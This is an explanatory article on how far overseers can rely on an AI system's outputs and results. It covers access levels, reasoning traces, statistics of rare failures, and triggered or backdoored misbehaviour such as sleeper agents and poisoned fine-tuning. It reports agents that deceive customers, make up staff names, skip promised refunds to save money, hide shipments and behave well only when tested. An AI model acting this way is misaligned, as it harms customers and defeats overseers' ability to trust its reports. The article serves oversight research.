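# When outcome-only monitoring is enough to oversee an AI system

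## What outcome-only monitoring looks at and what it leaves out

Outcome-only monitoring means overseeing an AI system by its outputs, its actions and the measured results of those actions, without examining the system's internals or how its developer trained it. Outputs are mostly text, such as the answer to a question. Actions are what an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, does with that software, such as sending an email, changing a database or moving money. Results are what the overseer can count afterwards, such as complaints, costs or accidents. The overseer may be the company that runs the system, an outside auditor or a regulator.

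Other forms of oversight let researchers study a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, or search the training data for the source of a fault. Outcome-only monitoring uses neither the weights nor the training data, and the question is which failures it can still catch.

People have good reasons to want outcome-only monitoring. It costs little, since a business already tracks its complaints and costs. It also protects trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should have deep access to AI companies, but accepts that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. The same test works on any design, so a company can replace one model with another and keep using it. And it measures what people care about, such as whether a customer got a refund, rather than the workings of the network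 that granted it. Goal-setting regulation, which sets the required safety result and leaves the method to the operator, rests on similar reasoning. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, by claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated, and the dispute continues.

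### A refund agent, step by step

Companies now sell AI agents for customer service. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced additions to its customer-service product, including agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Suppose an online shop puts such an agent in charge of refunds. A manager oversees it by reading a sample of its replies each week and tracking the complaint rate and the total refunded. One day a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken.

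| Step | What the manager can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | The text of the claim | Whether the lamp is really broken |
| The agent looks up the order and the refund policy | A log of both look-ups | Which facts and which rule carried weight |
| The model settles on a decision | Nothing | The computation, and any reasoning the model wrote on the way |
| The agent pays or refuses | The amount, in the accounts | What the agent would have done with a ruder customer, or one writing in another language |
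| The agent replies | The reply, if it falls in the sample | Every reply outside the sample |
| The customer reacts, or does not | A complaint or a review | The customer who gave up in silence, and the one who received too much and kept quiet |

An agent that grants refunds too readily will write pleasant replies and attract few complaints, so only the refund total will change. Amla (2026), an executive at the technology-services company Kyndryl, describes a customer who talked an agent into a refund and then left a glowing public review, after which the agent granted refunds more freely, against company policy. Digital Today carries what looks like the same story from an IBM executive, Suja Viswesan. Amla says the agent had begun to pursue customer satisfaction at the company's expense. That may be right, but the manager could not confirm it from the weekly figures, because refunds would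 also rise if a batch of lamps were faulty or if customers told one another which phrases work.

An agent that pays out too little does well on a different measure, the money it has left. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record at the time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs of a version in which models compete, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. During one run, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that it could save money by ignoring refund emails, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so.

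The bank balance shows none of this. A low refund total would have raised suspicion, although it could also mean that customers were satisfied that year. Unanswered refund emails are outcomes too, and an overseer who counted them would have found the fault without looking inside the model. Whether outcome-only monitoring catches a fault therefore depends heavily on which outcomes the overseer picks. Newer models also earn well by bad means. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy.

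### Levels of access

How much an overseer can examine depends on the access the developer gives them. Casper and colleagues classify this access using a scheme adapted from software testing. Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes for a particular input) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

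Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its code, documentation, training data and internal test results. It is separate from access to the model itself, so an auditor could have the developer's complete training records and still be unable to query the model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses much the same categories, sorting audit evidence by black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access.

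Black-box access describes what an overseer is permitted to examine, while outcome-only monitoring describes what the overseer actually checks. A developer who has the weights but checks only the outputs is therefore doing outcome-only monitoring. A black-box auditor can choose which questions to put to the system, whereas the shop's manager, watching live traffic, has to work with whatever customers happen to send. But the manager has a log of every payment, which the auditor may lack.

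*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the access each party typically has. A model's owner has white-box access. A company that deploys someone else's model has the logs, the prompts and the record of the agent's actions, which the paper calls grey-box access (Casper and colleagues use the term differently). A regulator who arrives after an incident has black-box access, meaning only the inputs, the outputs and whatever behaviour is visible from outside. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition has made companies more guarded about their data and designs, which makes black-box methods more attractive. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products.

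Some proposals tie the level of access to the stakes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a model of low systemic risk, and that evaluators need more access after a significant jump in capability.

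### The reasoning trace

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer with only black-box access may be able to read this text, but it is about how the model reached the answer, which outcome-only monitoring leaves out. An overseer who relies on the trace is using evidence about the process, so the trace is best treated as a source of evidence separate from both the outcomes and the internals.

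A small incident in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers real vending machines in offices, shows the difference. An employee asked who made sure that prices were fair. The agent, running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model, described a nonexistent pricing and finance team with a formal review process. When the employee pressed for names, it supplied four, with job titles. The reply reads like ordinary customer service, but in the trace the model wrote that it had no actual names to give and then made some up.

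Experiments also suggest that the trace can carry information the answer lacks. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass their computation through the same layers repeatedly, found that monitors did much worse when they saw only the model's actions than when they could read its reasoning. In several examples, the final answer no longer showed its link to a cue in the question, while the trace still did. But reading the trace doesn't always give an advantage. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues gave models factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

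A trace can also misdescribe the process. Li and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a behaviour monitorable when a monitor can detect it better than a baseline guess. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) draws the same distinction. Neither property guarantees the other. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which tests models on grade-school mathematics, argues that a model may need its trace to reach the right answer even when the derivation in it is wrong.

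Overseers often receive less than the full trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI deliberately exposes only summaries of its models' reasoning for safety reasons, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can omit the hedging and self-correction that a monitor would need and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### Before and after release

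An overseer can judge outcomes in tests before release, in live use, or in both. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses "monitoring" only for measurement after a system has entered at least partial working operation. The term "outcome-only monitoring" covers the periods before and after release, but they supply different evidence.

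Before release, the shop could write 500 imaginary refund claims, including some from strange or hostile customers, and decide the right answer to each in advance. Nobody would lose money when the agent failed. But the customers would be invented, and Rao and colleagues point out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They also point out that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so testing each claim once is not enough.

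In live use the customers are real, and the manager has no answer key showing which lamps were broken. Any fault that comes to light has already harmed someone. Even with only seven machines, staff at Andon Labs could read almost every customer conversation, but not every action and line of reasoning behind it. They had other language models scan the record in short overlapping sections, but these often lacked the context to judge whether the agent was telling the truth. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion may mislead within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and as users change their habits.

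### Three kinds of failure

Whether watching outcomes is enough depends largely on how the system fails. Some failures are rare. For example, the refund agent might send a customer someone else's home address once in 50,000 conversations, for no apparent reason. A manager who reads 200 conversations a week would see one such message about every five years.

Other failures appear only when the input contains certain cues. For example, the agent might decide every claim properly except when the customer writes in Portuguese, and then refuse valid ones. Harmful or unwanted behaviour of this kind is called conditional misalignment, and the cue that causes it is called the trigger. The failure may be common for people who supply the trigger, even if it is rare overall. Reading more conversations helps the manager find it only if some of them are in Portuguese.

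A deceptive failure produces evidence that looks right but is not. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes one in the Andon Labs simulation. A customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar asked for a refund, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed but never paid, reasoning that "every dollar matters". A reviewer who read only the reply would have approved of it, and would have had to compare promises with payments to find the problem. A model that recognises a test and behaves well only while the test lasts also belongs in this group, although its fault is conditional too, triggered by the absence of a test. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the overseer, whatever the motive. Andon Labs found it hard to tell deception in its own machines from forgetfulness or hallucination, in which a model confidently states falsehoods.

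### Missed faults and false alarms

A detection method can miss a real fault (a false negative) or raise an alarm over acceptable behaviour (a false positive). How likely an alarm is to indicate a real fault depends on the rates of these two errors and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are faulty.

Suppose that 100 of the shop's 100,000 conversations end in a wrong refund decision, and that an automatic checker flags 90 per cent of the wrong decisions and 1 per cent of the right ones. It will flag 90 wrong decisions and 999 right ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If only 10 conversations ended in a wrong decision, the same checker would flag 9 of them, along with about 1,000 right decisions. The manager would then have to read over a hundred flagged conversations to find each wrong decision, even though the checker is as accurate as before.

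A stricter checker tends to accept less incorrect work but reject more correct work. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code, and gave the jury the reference answers. The jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When the researchers required quoted evidence from the code for every step, the jury rejected almost everything, including sound analyses. Under the original rules, the jury gave exactly the right grade to 42 per cent of one model's analyses. A grader that marked them all correct without reading any would have scored 53 per cent, because that share of them was correct.

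## How rare a failure can clean test results rule out

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 10,000 imaginary claims before release, and every reply is acceptable. The address fault described earlier occurs once in 50,000 conversations, so an agent with that fault would still pass this test about four times in five. Clean results do limit how common a failure can be, and the limit is easy to calculate.

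### The 3/n bound

If an agent's failure rate on each claim is p, it handles n independent claims in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so np is about ln 20, or roughly 3, and p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one run in twenty would come out clean, so 3/n is called a 95 per cent upper bound. At 99 per cent confidence the bound is 4.6/n, and with one failure in the n tests, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/n.

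The same equation gives the number of tests needed to catch a failure. A tester needs about ln(1/η)/p tests to have probability 1 − η of seeing a failure of rate p at least once. For a 95 per cent chance, η is 0.05 and the tester needs about 3/p tests. The shop would need about 150,000 test conversations to have that chance of seeing the address fault at least once.

A bound that sounds strict can still allow many failures when enough people use the system. The table assumes a million uses a day.

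| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day within the bound | The same, if the grader catches half of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 2 |
| 6 million | 1 in 2 million | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column matters because a person or program has to decide whether each answer was a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) separates the failure from the judgement of it because an answer, unlike a coin toss, needs a grader. If the grader catches only a share s of the failures, the tester sees failures at the rate s × p, and the number of tests needed rises to ln(1/η)/(s × p). Ruling out a rate of one in a million then takes 6 million clean tests if the grader catches half the failures, instead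 of 3 million if it catches them all. False alarms also add work. If the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 acceptable replies, 3 million tests would leave 3,000 flags to check.

The formula also requires independent tests. If the shop writes 100 claims and makes 100 copies of each with different names and prices, it has 10,000 tests, but a fault that depends on the kind of claim gets only about 100 chances to appear. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats tasks as independent when the system effectively resets between them, and notes that long conversations and agentic work break this assumption because memory carries over. The refund agent, for example, grew more generous after a glowing review, and tests that wiped its memory before every claim would never have shown the change.

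### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Safety engineers faced this limit decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli asked how long it would take to show that flight software was safe enough by checking its outputs on test inputs. They required a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

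They then looked at two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Using data on six programs from an earlier experiment, they calculated that finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, a company that uses one AI model to check another can multiply the two failure rates only if the models make unrelated mistakes, and establishing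 that takes about as many tests as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches a system run without failure for a time t, they should give it an even chance of lasting for another t. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of safe running before giving the system an even chance of a billion more. A shorter test is enough only for someone who already had good reason to be confident in the system.

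A developer's record supplies those grounds only in part. If a method has produced a good system n times out of n, the same approach puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh system misses its target, even assuming it resembles the earlier ones. Repairs also weaken the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size, so confidence has to build up again through further operation without failure. Retraining an AI model to remove a fault raises the same worry, since it may change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault.

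The standard figures for driverless cars come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. Its benchmark is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/n bound with miles in place of tests. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Since real cars will sometimes kill people, the report also estimates how far the fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent. The fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that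 the injury rate is no higher.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list thread of December 2025, asked why the fleet should be only 100 cars and calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but those cars would be in ordinary use, and any deaths would be real. The calculation also assumes, as Strigini spelled out in a message quoted by Derek Jones (2025), that neither the system nor the way people use it changes in the meantime, but 14 years without a software update seems unlikely.

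Language models are much easier to test than cars. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, so running 3 million tests is mainly a question of money. Butler and Finelli allowed for systems like this. They noted that software that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet their target in 16 days of testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and argued that this made doubts about the test set-up and the grader more important. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since it depends on the system and the evidence. But popular AI products require many more tests. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Ruling out a failure that happens more than once a day at that volume would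 take 7.5 billion clean tests, or three days of the product's entire traffic with every answer graded.

### Forecasting from a small test

A pass-or-fail test does not record how close each query came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to predict failures that never occurred in the test. The method has four steps.

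1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it receives that query. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, although a single try would almost always count it as safe.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, work out what share of all queries score at least as high. If the extremes follow a common pattern called the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of this share falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. Fit that line.
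4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n, with n the number of queries expected after release. Convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous query among the n.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in a test of 1,000 queries the top query in 100 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴ and the top query in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. On a straight line, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it fell from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters, so it should fall to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.7 at 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed about 2 per cent of the time, or twenty times as often as the top query in the test.

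Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen danger level and how likely it is that at least one answer in the whole deployment will show the behaviour. This probability can be high even if no single query is dangerous. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing will produce ten failures on average.

To check the forecasts, they had a version of Claude write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, 100,000 for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them (a base model has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant). The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72 per cent of the time.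 That is a generous margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent would count as correct if the true value were anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large.

Most of these forecasts used a shortcut, tracking the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which a tester can calculate in a single pass from the model's output probabilities. This shortcut requires more than black-box access and ignores every other wording of the same instructions. The researchers also tried a version that needs only outputs. They sampled at least 100 complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. These forecasts were accurate, with an average error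 of 0.17 orders of magnitude for the worst query, but they required at least a million answers.

All of these models date from 2024, and none of the tests involved a model acting as an agent. One experiment tested for misaligned choices with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and the forecasts were also close there. The authors caution that such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended tasks.

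The other worry is how far the forecasts extend beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested it that far. Butler and Finelli give an example of how such an expectation can go wrong. Two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours should, if their failures are independent, fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the time between joint failures by a factor of a thousand.

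### When tests and real use differ

The 3/n bound and the straight-line forecast both assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the system will receive in use. The overall failure rate is a sum in which each kind of query contributes its share of use multiplied by its own failure rate. If the tester leaves out a kind of query that occurs in use, the test results don't include its contribution to that rate.

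Suppose the refund agent handles a million claims a day, one in 1,000 of them is a valid claim in Portuguese, and the agent refuses 90 per cent of those. It then wrongly turns away 900 customers a day. About 3,300 tests drawn at random from real claims would give the shop a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault. But if all its tests were in English, the shop could run 3 million without a failure and conclude that the agent fails on less than one claim in a million, when the true rate is 900 times higher. Extrapolating from the ten highest scores wouldn't help either, because they would all come from English queries, so the line would only describe how the agent treats English speakers.

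Jones and colleagues say they did not study such shifts. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that users put new models to new purposes. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software in 1993. They wrote that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

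Rewording a request can make a very rare failure common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had the model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target models. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries, but 19 per cent of the time for one rewording of it. A tester who had tried only the original wording, even 10,000 times, would almost certainly have called the model safe on that subject.

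### Estimating rare events with fewer samples

In 2026, several research groups published methods for measuring small failure probabilities without millions of samples. Most of these methods need more than the model's outputs.

Angell and colleagues first showed how much testing a single response can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when the researchers took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once.

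They use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 responses every time. They build an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely, and they sample from the copy. Then they weight each answer to correct for the change. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this correction, the average matches the original model's failure rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would usually contain no failures. It also doesn't need the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues relied on. But it requires the model's weights, and its results are only as good as the language model used to identify harmful answers.

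Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and shift sampling effort among its responses while it writes them. Their program generates many responses at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it sorts the unfinished responses into groups, copies responses in groups that have few, and drops some from crowded groups. It gives each response a weight and adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is therefore right on average however the program forms the groups, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

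The test case was a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 tries from a particular opening. The best version of the program, which sorted the early fragments by the model's internal representations, was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. When the program used only a toxicity score for the text so far, it was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, because a story that will turn toxic often shows no sign of it in the first few words. The best version's average over 40 runs was within about 4 per cent of the reference figure, but the spread between single runs was larger than the estimate.

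Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate much lower probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method works on the model's activations, and they tested it only on tiny models of one, two and four layers, where the event was that a particular word fragment became the model's top choice. They also warn that when a method searches through possible inputs and finds none that causes the event, its estimate is exactly zero, which an overseer could mistake for evidence of safety. Which method did best depended on how the scoring weighted different errors. One that tends to overestimate did best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily.

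Other methods vary the inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that uses a small number of trials to learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, asks more of those, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. For models that err on between one question in 1,000 and one in 10,000, it reports a standard error of about 1 per cent of the failure rate. Direct testing would need about 100 million questions to be as precise for a model that errs on one in 10,000. In principle the method needs only the model's answers and a way to mark them, but it relies on failures clustering in recognisable kinds of question.

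*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for overseers who have only a model's outputs. It starts with up to 1,000 random prompts, generated with the help of a small, separate model. It keeps the tenth that produced the most extreme responses, makes variations on them, and repeats the process until enough responses cross a danger threshold. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth. The researchers used RareTrap to estimate how often a model writes or reasons past 20,000 tokens (word fragments). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, they estimated a probability of about one in 3,000 from 3,700 queries. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user received no text.

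Those figures do not measure how often customers meet the problem, because the prompts are strings of tokens favoured by the small model's geometry. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial ones. Swapping the small model for another changed the estimates for some target models by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their numbers as a common measure for comparing models. They also note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests a model on realistic conversations, loses precision when failures are rare enough. RareTrap also needs a failure that comes in degrees. A response of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, so the program can use response length to choose which prompts to vary next. If the failure is the refund agent sending out the wrong home address, there may be no near misses to guide the search.

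## Faults that appear only under particular conditions

A refund agent that refuses valid claims in Portuguese may have learned to do so without anyone intending it. Training adjusts a model to reproduce examples, so if an unwanted behaviour often appears in them alongside a feature such as a language, topic or layout, the model can learn to produce the behaviour only when that feature is present. Most test questions lack the feature, so the average score mainly reflects how the model behaves without it.

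In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully when the prompt contained a cue, such as a particular current year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a cue like this looks benign, whereas older backdoors relied on rare or obviously odd strings of text. Hubinger and colleagues found that, under some conditions, the behaviour survived all three methods they used to try to remove it: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

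The main discovery since then is that ordinary training can create a trigger by accident, and that attempts to correct a fault can instead hide the fault behind a trigger. Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Triggers hijack language circuits*, also suggest why triggers are hard to remove. They studied planted triggers that make a model switch language, and found that these work largely through the parts of the network that normally determine the output language, so a developer can't simply cut out a separate piece of the model.

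### How a trigger forms by accident

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant using many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several odd habits of the model Tülu 3 to its published training datasets. About 250 training examples contained a question about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and an answer correcting the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to object to questions worded this way even when the attribution was true, and would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The false corrections became less common when the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples or added examples with true attributions.

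Commercial models have similar faults, although outsiders can't trace the causes. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Users and staff noticed the habit by reading outputs, and OpenAI linked it to the Nerdy personality by comparing traffic across personality settings. But OpenAI needed its training records to find the cause, which was that one of the rewards used to train the personality had favoured creature metaphors. The habit had also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, which made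 it easier to notice.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 copies of two small models to show one of four behaviours, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation). Behaviour learned under a prompt like "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread to other prompts. The more a prompt shifted the model's internal state away from its default, the more closely the behaviour was tied to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. General tests are therefore more likely to miss a fault that the model learned in an unusual setting.

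### Bad training data mixed with good

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and found that the models also behaved harmfully in many ways unrelated to coding. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three proposed remedies: diluting the bad data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three improved results on ordinary questions, but the models could still misbehave when given a particular cue.

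For the first experiment, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the recipes were poisoned. Then they asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

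After training on the 20 per cent mixture, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3 per cent for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4 per cent for one about guests at a seafood dinner. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10 per cent poisoned recipes, so a general test could have caught the fault.

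In the second set of experiments, the researchers trained on the insecure code mixed with harmless chat, or on the code first and the chat afterwards. The cue was a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. They also retested a dataset that earlier work had found harmless, in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The cue there was a note saying the question was for a class.

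| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
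| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data from 90 to 20 per cent barely changed how often the model gave misaligned answers when the cue was present. The ordinary test, without the cue, showed no apparent problem at either level. Some misalignment remained even at 5 per cent. On a few questions, misaligned answers with the cue were most common at an intermediate share of bad data, so removing some of it could make those answers worse.

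Training on harmless chat afterwards worked much better, but the remaining rate of 0.41 per cent was still about ten times the rate without the cue. The classroom result depended heavily on the model.

With the cue present, the bad answers extended beyond code and poison to harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception on unrelated subjects. The cue can also be something real users often ask for. Dubiński and colleagues also trained the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture containing bad security advice, and it looked well behaved until they added a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

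### Inoculation prompts as triggers

The third remedy is to add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* gives the example of a model trained on answers that are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. If the training prompts also say "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

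But the instruction can itself become a trigger. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make what a model learns depend on that prompt. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model without the prompt.

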